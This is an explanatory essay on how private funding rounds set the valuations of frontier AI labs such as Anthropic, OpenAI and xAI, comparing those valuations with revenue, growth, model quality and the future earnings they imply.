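# What the funding rounds and valuations of frontier AI labs reveal and distort

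## How a private AI lab gets a valuation

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available capability. These companies have raised most of their money through private funding rounds, in which they negotiate the sale of new shares to investors they choose, without using a stock exchange. Each round produces a valuation, a single figure for what the whole company is worth. *Anthropic stock*, a page kept by Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists Anthropic's valuation as $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026. These valuations are set differently from the market value of a listed company like Apple, though newspapers report the two in much the same way.

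### Why the labs need outside money

A lab rents or reserves chips and spends months training a model on them before it can charge customers for that model. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, by Kanchwala, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing power and infrastructure in 2025 and took in nearly $4.6 billion of revenue. OpenAI's gap was wider, with revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the OpenAI numbers as reported rather than filed because the audited accounts reached the public through the journalist Ed Zitron. The *Financial Times* verified them.

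Anthropic's own numbers come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026. A prospectus (in the United States, a Form S-1) is the document a company must file with the securities regulator, the SEC, before it sells shares to the public. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, found in it more than $500 billion of computing commitments that the company largely cannot cancel, including at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Customers have promised Anthropic far less. Most of them pay for what they use, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that they can leave at any time.

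By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive. Anthropic's case for more capital therefore had little to do with current expenses. The money backs contracts that run for seven to ten years, and $131 billion would cover only about a quarter of the lower estimate of what the company has promised to pay.

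### Who supplies it

Companies label private funding rounds by letter, and Anthropic's round of May 2026 was its Series H. Anthropic (2026) named about thirty investors, led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Firms like these four run venture and growth funds, which pool other people's money to buy stakes in young companies. GIC and Temasek from Singapore and MGX from Abu Dhabi also took part. They are sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which manage ordinary people's savings, invested too.

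Technology companies made up the rest. Amazon put in $5 billion, and the chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined. These are strategic investors, meaning they also sell to, buy from or compete with the lab, so some of their money may come back to them as payment for chips or computing. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion. Investors often pay big commitments in instalments, called tranches, and in many cases pay them only if the lab meets a condition.

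Some investors buy shares from existing holders, so the lab itself raises no money. In a tender offer, staff or early backers sell their shares in an organised sale. Labs pay their employees partly in shares, and while the company is private, a tender offer may be the only practical way for employees to turn those shares into cash. Between tender offers, existing holders sell to other investors on the secondary market, usually with the company's consent.

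### A round, step by step

To start a funding round, the company's executives decide roughly how much they want to raise and show confidential figures to selected investors. During its 2026 fundraising, Anthropic projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, a first quarterly operating profit of $559 million, and $70 billion of revenue by 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

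A lead investor (in May, a group of four) then negotiates with the company over the price of one new share and the rights attached to it. Once they agree, other investors decide whether to invest at that price, and they rarely renegotiate the terms.

Investors buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights. The main one is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it winds up, preferred shareholders receive a set amount before common shareholders, who are mostly founders and staff, get anything. Forge lists a preference of one times the purchase price for the May shares, so an investor who paid $589.01 for a share would be entitled to $589.01 before common shareholders were paid.

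The last step is multiplication. The company takes the new price and applies it to the fully diluted share count, which includes every share that exists and every share that could come into existence from staff options, convertible notes (explained below) and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The result is the post-money valuation, so called because it counts the new money as part of the company. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation. For May 2026:

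- Post-money valuation: $589.01 × about 1.64 billion shares = $965 billion
- Pre-money valuation: $965 billion − $65 billion = $900 billion
- Portion of the company sold: $65 billion ÷ $965 billion = about 6.7%

That is the textbook version, and it assumes that everyone paid the same price. Forge's breakdown of the round is messier.

| Price per share | Money | Shares | Portion of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
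| $589.01 | $59.5 billion | 101.0 million | 6.2% |
| $50.48 | $3.6 billion | 70.7 million | 4.3% |
| $20.93 | $1.9 billion | 92.8 million | 5.7% |

The cheap shares most likely came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when stated conditions are met, often at a price agreed long before. Forge does not label them as convertible notes, but Amazon received shares at $50.48 in November 2024, and shares priced at $20.93 appear in every Anthropic round since March 2025. If that is right, investors at the headline price got about 6% of the company for $59.5 billion, while note holders got about 10% for $5.5 billion. At $589.01 each, the note holders' shares were worth about $96 billion on paper.

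Convertible notes also account for most of the $80.7 billion six-month net loss in the prospectus, according to Almazora. When a company's share price rises, the shares it owes to note holders become more valuable, and the company books the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss, the loss from running the business, was $693 million.

### What a small sale does to the price of the whole

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation comes from investors offering about $60 billion for about 6% of the company and the same share price being applied to the rest. A small change in the negotiated price therefore changes the total a lot. If the lead investors had negotiated a price one-tenth lower, the pre-money valuation would have been $810 billion and the post-money valuation $875 billion. Anthropic would have raised the same $65 billion, but its headline valuation would have been $90 billion lower.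 The calculation also values common shares at the price of preferred shares. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) set out to correct this in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, using a model of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion.

An investor who thinks a listed company is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Short sellers push an inflated price down and have a reason to publish what they find. Private labs have no short sellers. *The Valuation and Governance Bubbles of Silicon Valley* (Fried, 2019) calls the result "one-sided market sentiment", meaning that optimists can act on their view while pessimists can only stay away. The paper was prompted by WeWork, an office-rental company whose private valuation fell from $47 billion in 2019 to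 $2.9 billion by March 2020, according to *Corporate Adolescence*.

A longer version of the same essay, *The Valuation and Governance Bubbles of Silicon Valley* (2019), adds a motive for overpaying. Venture managers earn a share of their fund's profits. If the fund is doing badly, only a few very big wins will earn them anything, so they may prefer a risky company at a high price to a sound one at a fair price. The essay also concedes that some people would see the absence of short sellers as a good thing, since not all short sellers trade on an honest estimate of value.

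This may apply less to a round of $65 billion. A few enthusiasts can fill a $50 million round, but Anthropic needed dozens of institutions, several of them professionally cautious, and any of them could have refused. That makes it harder to attribute the May price to a few overexcited funds. But a refusal doesn't affect the price as long as someone else buys the shares, and nobody outside the company knows how many investors refused.

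The lab also chooses when to raise money, so it can do so after a strong quarter or a well-received model and wait out a bad spell. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, it said this gave it the option to go public, depending on market conditions. A lab also chooses its buyers, and it has a legal reason to monitor who they are, because a company that passes 2,000 shareholders generally has to start filing public reports even if it hasn't listed. One commenter on the finance newsletter OnlyCFO guesses that this rule is why Anthropic and OpenAI have issued warnings about share sales.

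A private lab also chooses which figures to make public. When Anthropic announced its May round, the only sales figure it gave was run-rate revenue of more than $47 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year, and it is unaudited. This figure held up well, as the prospectus put second-quarter revenue at about $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year. But revenue for all of 2025 was only $4.59 billion. The revenue multiple, which is valuation divided by yearly revenue, was therefore about 21 on the run rate and about 210 on 2025 revenue. Both multiples are correct, but the May announcement gave readers only the revenue figure needed to calculate the lower, more flattering one.

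### How a listed share differs

A listed company's market value is also the price of one share times the number of shares, and on most days only a small fraction of its shares trade. In that respect it is no sounder than a private valuation. But anyone can buy or sell the shares on any trading day, using the same published accounts. In *Unicorniphobia*, Platt (2023) describes two alternative sets of rules for the largest American companies. Unlike large private companies, listed ones make extensive regular disclosures and face short sellers, analysts, activist hedge funds and a realistic threat of an SEC investigation or a shareholder lawsuit.

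Anthropic moved from one set of rules to the other in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that its common shares had never had a public market. It also warns buyers that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that the law requires to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, so they should not expect it to put profit first in every case. Anthropic (2026) sold the shares at $83, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. That price made the company worth about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reported. (A lower price per share than in May went with a higher valuation because there were by then about eleven times as many shares.)

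OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft prospectus, and said in June that a listing might be "a while" off, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Will Rhind, who runs the fund company GraniteShares, told Almazora that investors would measure every other private AI company against Anthropic's daily share price.

Well before that, private prices had reached the stock market through the accounts of listed investors. An investor has to record a value, called the mark, even for a stake that has no market price, and often takes it from the latest round. AllMind notes that Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

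### Two ways to read the price

Some people consider a lab's valuation informative because it reflects what investors expect the technology to do and what they expect customers to pay for it. Those investors stand to lose billions, and they have seen the projections, questioned the executives and tried the models before agreeing on a price. Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption about cybersecurity in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*. They call firms' valuations an "almost direct metric" of their sectors' potential, although they had to estimate many valuations missing from their data. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives this view some support. The company had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter and took in about $11.6 billion.

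Others see mostly enthusiasm and strategy. Fortune (2026) described "relentless" demand for the May round, "rabid" competition for Anthropic's shares on the secondary market, and fear of missing out on both, when the public had "no real numbers yet". It also reported speculation that Anthropic could dampen demand for its less profitable rival's shares by listing first, which would make the timing of a share sale a competitive move. Investors' own explanations are limited evidence. When ICONIQ led the September 2025 round, its partner Divesh Makan said in Anthropic's (2025) press release that the investment reflected "our belief in their values", but such statements are common in press releases, and ICONIQ had presumably assessed the finances too.

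An informative price should rise and fall with a lab's revenue and the quality of its models, and it should stay roughly the same once short sellers and ordinary shareholders can trade the stock. Enthusiasm alone can raise the price as long as the company chooses who buys its shares.

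## Whether valuations have followed revenue, growth or model quality

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot) have each sold shares several times since 2023, so we can check what changed along with their prices. The table lists the main sales with the run-rate revenue that the company or the press had reported by then. Most of the 2025 and 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from company announcements. Most of the older figures, and all of xAI's valuations, come from press reports and are less certain.

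| Lab | Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2023 | $0.3 billion | $27–29 billion | not reported | – |
| OpenAI | February 2024 (tender offer) | not disclosed | $80 billion or more | $1.6–2 billion | 40–50 |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | up to $40 billion | $300 billion | $4–5.5 billion | 55–75 |
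| OpenAI | October 2025 (tender offer) | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | about $12 billion | 42 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | almost $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $0.45 billion | about $4 billion | not reported | – |
| Anthropic | early 2024 | $0.75 billion | about $18 billion | about $0.1 billion | about 180 |
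| Anthropic | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $1.3 billion | 47 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| xAI | May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion | not reported | – |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | about $50 billion | not reported | – |
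| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | about $230 billion | about $0.4 billion | over 500 |

OpenAI's run rates are mostly one month's revenue times twelve. The company took in $300 million in August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and $2 billion a month by March 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). The March 2025 row gives a range because OpenAI puts its revenue at the end of 2024 at $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, while press reports put the run rate that December at $5.5 billion. The figure for Anthropic's March 2025 round is the $1 billion run rate of December 2024 plus the 30% growth VentureBeat reported for the following two months.

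Comparing one company's rows with each other is safer than comparing the two companies. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon or another cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from partners such as Microsoft. Dong (董), relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, writes that investors tried to convert one measure into the other but didn't have enough information. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's revenue would be lower and its multiples higher, by an unknown amount.

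Run rates can also be wrong. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) gave a figure of $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. KSL reported in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* that a source told Reuters OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion. The November price is 25 times the lower figure and 18 times the higher one.

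### How much of the rise came from revenue

A valuation can rise because revenue is higher or because the multiple of revenue is higher. The next table splits the rise in Anthropic's valuation into those two factors, which multiply to give the total change.

| Period | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to September 2025 | × 3.0 | × 3.8 | × 0.77 |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | × 2.1 | × 2.8 | × 0.74 |
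| February to May 2026 | × 2.5 | × 3.4 | × 0.76 |
| Whole period | × 15.7 | × 36 | × 0.43 |

Revenue growth more than accounts for the increase in Anthropic's valuation, since the multiple of revenue that investors paid fell by about a quarter from each round to the next. If they had still been paying 47 times revenue in May 2026, the valuation would have been $2.2 trillion. About 12% of the rise was the $108 billion that investors put in or promised in the three later rounds.

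A falling multiple could mean that investors were becoming less optimistic, or that they had been paying for future revenue all along and less of the growth still lay ahead. One way to check is to divide each price by the run rate Anthropic reached five or six months later. The March 2025 price was 12 times the August 2025 run rate, the September 2025 price was 13 times the February 2026 run rate, and the May 2026 price was 12 times the $81 billion that Parekh (2026) gave in *AI* in late November. These ratios vary much less than those in the first table, which is consistent with investors pricing in near-term revenue and predicting it roughly correctly.

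The February 2026 round was an exception. Its valuation was only about 6 times July's $65 billion run rate, or about half the usual multiple. Investors had evidently not foreseen how much revenue would grow that spring, although Anthropic (2026) was already telling the public that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. An obvious weakness of this calculation is that it covers only one, very successful company. Investors who paid similar prices for a lab that then stopped growing would seem to have predicted its revenue far less well.

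OpenAI's valuation also rose mainly because of revenue. Between October 2024 and November 2026, its valuation grew eightfold and its revenue run rate about fourteenfold. Fortune calculated that the October 2024 valuation was 13 times the $11.6 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025. Actual 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, which made the multiple 12.

The exception is the round of March 2025, when OpenAI's valuation had nearly doubled in under six months while its run rate had grown by between 10% and 50%. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led the round, had joined OpenAI two months earlier in announcing Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. SoftBank may have been paying for that plan. The multiple then fell in each of the next three sales.

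Anthropic's revenue multiple kept falling at first when the company went public. In August 2026, six of its backers expected it to list at $2 trillion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, calculated this as 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed revenue. It would have been 31 times the July run rate. The company listed at about $1.49 trillion, or 18 times the November run rate. But its shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. On a fully diluted basis, that added roughly $500 billion to its valuation and raised the multiple to about 24.

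Pejic attributes the jump to Anthropic's addition to a large stock index, which obliges funds that copy the index to buy the shares, and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. The news concerns model quality, but the index change has nothing to do with the business. Revenue can't have changed much in a week. So the price follows revenue closely over several months, but other things can move the price by a third in the meantime.

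xAI's price never had much to do with sales. In the third quarter of 2025 it reportedly earned $107 million, which makes the January 2026 valuation more than 500 times its annualised revenue. That overstates the case, because investors were also buying the social network X, which xAI had absorbed in 2025. With X's sales of perhaps $3 billion a year included, the multiple drops to about 70, still roughly twice what investors paid for OpenAI two months later.

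xAI's investors were paying partly for hardware. The company had built Colossus, one of the world's largest AI data centres. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a share swap that valued it at $250 billion, and now rents part of Colossus to xAI's rival Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its May 2026 round, it listed an agreement with SpaceX for chips in Colossus 1 and 2. xAI has had no valuation of its own since the purchase. SpaceX was due to list in June at $1.8 trillion, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026), but that figure covers rockets, satellites and AI together.

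### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, more than twice Anthropic's. Anthropic's May round then put its valuation above OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026).

Trades between investors on the secondary market suggest that the comparison was fair to OpenAI, even though its price was two months old by then. In July, these trades implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Anthropic's figure rests on few trades because almost nobody was willing to sell its shares, but OpenAI's had risen only 7% since March.

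Quarterly revenue changed places at about the same time. The third-quarter figures and growth rates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), together with the numbers the two companies gave earlier, produce this approximate record:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
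| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion |

OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter and much less in the second. The May round closed two months into the second quarter, when investors had already seen Anthropic's projection of $10.9 billion. The difference in accounting is too small to explain Anthropic's second-quarter lead, because its cloud partners would have had to keep 42% of everything it sold to bring its revenue down to OpenAI's level.

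Much of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on them, and Pejic puts its share of business spending on access to language models at 55%, nearly double OpenAI's. That estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic shareholder with an interest in the result. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with it, though. In March 2026, businesses supplied only a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue, while more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week.

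The spread of AI coding helps explain the timing, since Anthropic had already focused on businesses for years. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, to the general public in May 2025. By that September, Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $500 million, according to Anthropic, and by February 2026 it was more than $2.5 billion, having doubled since the start of the year. That was still under a fifth of the company's total. Claude Code's revenue excludes what Anthropic earns from other companies that build coding products on its models and pay for each use.

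Faster growth explains the labs' valuations less well than it appears to. If investors had been paying for growth, they should have paid more per dollar of revenue for the faster-growing company. But in February and March 2026 they paid 27 times revenue for Anthropic, which was growing more than tenfold a year, and 36 times for OpenAI, which had taken 15 months to grow sixfold. They may have doubted that Anthropic could sustain its growth, or placed a value on ChatGPT's enormous audience. Either way, Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's at a lower multiple, so the difference came entirely from Anthropic's higher revenue.

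Growth also doesn't explain what happened afterwards. In the third quarter both companies' revenue grew by a little under 50%, and Anthropic's valuation stayed higher than OpenAI's. Parekh called the two labs' values roughly even in late November, but he was comparing OpenAI's private valuation with the value of Anthropic's traded shares alone, about $1.2 trillion. Private valuations are normally fully diluted, and on that basis Anthropic was worth nearly $1.5 trillion even at that week's low price.

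Profit margins match the timing of the valuations better. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter when it raised money in May (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*), while OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.1 billion in the same quarter. Investors could see that Anthropic might soon cover its own costs, while OpenAI would need to keep selling shares.

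But losses can't have mattered much. OpenAI lost another $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), and still sold shares in November at a price 47% higher than in March, though lower than it had first asked for. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) names SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the buyers, and the round had reached $15 billion within a week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That month, Anthropic's listed shares traded at 18 times revenue, while OpenAI's private shares sold at 25 times. The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap* treats the two companies' prices as evidence that private investors had become more optimistic than public ones. Pejic thinks OpenAI would struggle to get close to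 its private price on the stock market because its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's.

Parekh found that the two labs' best public models tied at about 174 in late November on an index of general capability kept by Epoch AI, a research group. The labs also charged the same list price for them. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter was 70% higher than the other lab's, so general capability can't account for the difference between the two companies, at least by the end of the year.

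Capability at particular kinds of paid work may account for much more. Fiegerman wrote in June that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers. Similarly, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth had been slow in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. He also credited OpenAI's coding tools and an office application. Brockman was describing his own company while it was raising money, but The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gave the same two causes, newer models and business products. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, which makes it hard to know how much of the recovery came from the better model.

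The frequent overlap between funding rounds and model releases is weak evidence that valuations follow model quality, because a lab that releases a new model every couple of months will have a recent one whenever it raises money. Anthropic announced its March 2025 round just after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its February 2026 round came a week after Claude Opus 4.6, and its May round came with Opus 4.8.

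The dates best support the explanation that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation because of its sales to businesses, especially for coding, with the prospect of a profit helping. Better models seem to have raised valuations mostly by bringing in customers, a few months after release. OpenAI could therefore regain the lead, since by November, according to Brockman, most of its revenue came from businesses too.

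### Labs without a product

Some labs have no customers, so their valuations can't be based on current revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Three months later, with ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025, with about twenty employees, it reportedly raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

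The second valuation of Sutskever's company comes to $1.6 billion per employee. It was more than six times the valuation seven months earlier, though in that time the company had released no model, published no results and earned nothing. The entire increase reflects what investors believed about Sutskever's research, what he told them privately, and how much they wanted a stake in the field.

Thinking Machines Lab is a less extreme case. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025, and in July it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, again before it had a product. In October it released Tinker, a service that lets researchers adapt existing open models to their own purposes. Within weeks the press reported talks about a new round at around $50 billion. A specialised tool that had been on sale for a month can hardly have quadrupled the company's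 value, so investors were still paying mainly for the team.

A team can leave, however, whereas customer contracts and data centres stay with the company. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Meta and OpenAI got some of the people that investors had paid for without having to buy the companies' shares.

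Investing at these prices is also less risky than it looks. An investor who puts in $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation owns a sixth of a company that starts with at least $2 billion in the bank. If the lab fails early, preferred shareholders are repaid from the remaining cash before common shareholders, so they may get much of their money back.

### Chinese labs

Chinese labs are technically close to American ones but have been valued far lower. Two of them listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a month before Anthropic's $380 billion round. Their offer prices valued Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, at about $6.6 billion and MiniMax, known for its video generator and chatbots, at about $6.5 billion. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had raised $500 million at the end of 2025 at a reported valuation of $4.3 billion.

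Revenue multiples suggest that the market values Chinese labs at a premium, even though their total valuations are much lower than Anthropic's. MiniMax's prospectus showed revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, or about $71 million a year, so its valuation was around 90 times revenue. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $27 million, which makes its multiple over 120. Anthropic's multiple was 27 the next month. Its valuation was nearly 60 times that of either Chinese company, but its revenue was about 200 times MiniMax's and more than 250 times Zhipu's.

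So investors were paying more for each dollar of Chinese revenue, which was very small. The shares then rose steeply, with MiniMax's doubling on the first day, and this pushed the multiples even higher. Both companies were young and growing fast, and Anthropic's multiple was about 180 at a similar stage.

The low revenue has several likely causes. Chinese labs give many of their best models away, and competition at home keeps prices down. Chinese businesses are used to paying less for software than American businesses are, and many American and European companies are reluctant to send their data to a Chinese supplier. American export controls also limit how many advanced chips the labs can buy to train models and run them for customers. Anthropic, by contrast, signed agreements for around ten gigawatts of new computing capacity in the weeks before its May round.

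DeepSeek shows how far a lab's valuation can diverge from the quality of its models. The lab grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its research. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Within days, investors' reaction to the release cut the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia by almost $600 billion in a single trading session. DeepSeek had no valuation, because it had never sold shares to outside investors.

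Zhipu and Moonshot were valued lower relative to Anthropic than the capability of their models alone would justify. This suggests that investors also pay for access to customers and chips, but the Chinese labs are short of both, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

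## What future a valuation assumes

When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, the company had yet to complete a profitable quarter. They were paying for profits they expected years later. Investors rarely publish these expectations, but anyone can work backward from the price to calculate what Anthropic would have to earn to justify it.

### Working backwards from a price

A company has many possible futures. Its value today is the sum of what it would be worth in each of them, weighted by how likely each one is:

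Value today = sum over all scenarios of [probability × future profit × profit multiple ÷ (1 + required return)^years]

The profit multiple is what buyers will pay at that future date for each dollar of yearly profit, and it is higher if they expect profits to keep growing. The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for tying up their money and taking a risk. Dividing by it, which investors call discounting, converts future money into today's money. The formula leaves out any cash that shareholders receive before that date, but a lab that spends everything it earns on computing has none to pay out.

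Suppose for now that only one future is possible and that investors want 15% a year. Over the four and a half years from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would have to grow by a factor of 1.15^4.5, or about 1.88, to $1.81 trillion. If Anthropic then has $400 billion of yearly revenue and keeps 25% of it as profit, it earns $100 billion. Buyers would have to pay about 18 times that profit, which is around the multiple at which large, established companies often trade. The revenue is the difficult part, because $400 billion is more than eight times the run rate Anthropic announced in May 2026.

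Other assumptions about the margin and the multiple lead to very different revenue requirements. Each figure in this table is the 2030 revenue that would justify the same $965 billion:

| Profit multiple | 15% margin | 25% margin | 35% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $1,005 billion | $603 billion | $431 billion |
| 18 | $670 billion | $402 billion | $287 billion |
| 25 | $483 billion | $290 billion | $207 billion |

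None of these margins or multiples is outlandish, yet the highest requirement is nearly five times the lowest. The required return matters too, because investors who want 10% a year need the company to be worth $1.48 trillion by the end of 2030, while those who want 20% need $2.19 trillion.

Now suppose that Anthropic has a 50% chance of success and that its shares are worth nothing if it fails. The successful case must then be worth twice as much, or $3.62 trillion. That means 36 times a profit of $100 billion, or 18 times a profit of $200 billion. Investors would earn 34% a year if the company succeeded, which averages out to 15% once they count the failures. (Some investors skip the probabilities and simply demand a return of 30% or more from risky companies. Doing both would count the risk of failure twice.)

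If revenue stalled, Anthropic's shareholders could lose everything, even though another company might buy its models and customer base. Anthropic would still owe most of the money it has promised for computing, and its suppliers would be paid before its shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts these commitments at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030.

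Issuing more shares dilutes existing shareholders, which raises the required valuation further. If today's shareholders own only 90% of Anthropic by 2030, the whole company must be worth $2.01 trillion for their part to be worth $1.81 trillion. Anthropic's stock market listing accounted for much of that 10% dilution. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, the company set out to raise up to $90.4 billion at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. At those figures, new investors would own about 6.5% of the company. Their money does help Anthropic reach the higher valuation, provided that the company spends it well. Shares that staff receive as pay bring in no cash.

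### What analysts think Anthropic must earn

PitchBook, which sells data on private markets, published its own version of this calculation in June 2026. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates that a $965 billion valuation requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for a lab are mostly computing.

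Rolfes used free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment, instead of profit. The calculation assumes a 12% required return and cash flow that grows by 3% a year forever after 2030. Under those assumptions, a company is worth about 11 times its annual free cash flow (1 ÷ [0.12 − 0.03]), and Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion in free cash flow in 2030. Rolfes expects a mature company with that gross margin to turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow. Dividing $120 billion by 35% gives the lower revenue figure, and dividing $135 billion by 30% gives the higher one.

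A company with a gross margin of 40% and a free cash flow margin of 30% has only 10 cents of each dollar of revenue for salaries, taxes, buildings and everything else. Rolfes concedes, however, that treating 2030 as the end of fast growth is conservative. If Anthropic were still growing quickly by then, buyers would pay more than 11 times its cash flow, and Anthropic could justify the price with less revenue.

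Rolfes also valued the company under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Gross margin | 2030 revenue | Fair value in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Rolfes attached no probabilities to these cases, but the formula can be used to work out which probabilities would justify the price. Using the middle of each range, an investor who gave the bear case a 20% chance would have to give the bull case about 50% to arrive at $965 billion. The May investors were therefore more optimistic than Rolfes, accepted a lower return, or expected growth to continue well beyond 2030.

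Anthropic has made progress on both conditions. Rolfes calculated from Anthropic's computing costs that its gross margin rose from about 29% in the first quarter of 2026 to a projected 44% in the second, though a temporary discount on SpaceX's Colossus data centre helped. If some of that computing went into training new models, the margin on serving customers was higher. Run-rate revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, so it would have to grow four- to sixfold to be in the required range in 2030.

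But the price has also risen. Anthropic listed in November at $1.49 trillion. For an investor to earn 15% a year, the company must be worth about $2.65 trillion by the end of 2030. At a 25% profit margin and a valuation of 18 times earnings, that requires almost $590 billion in annual revenue.

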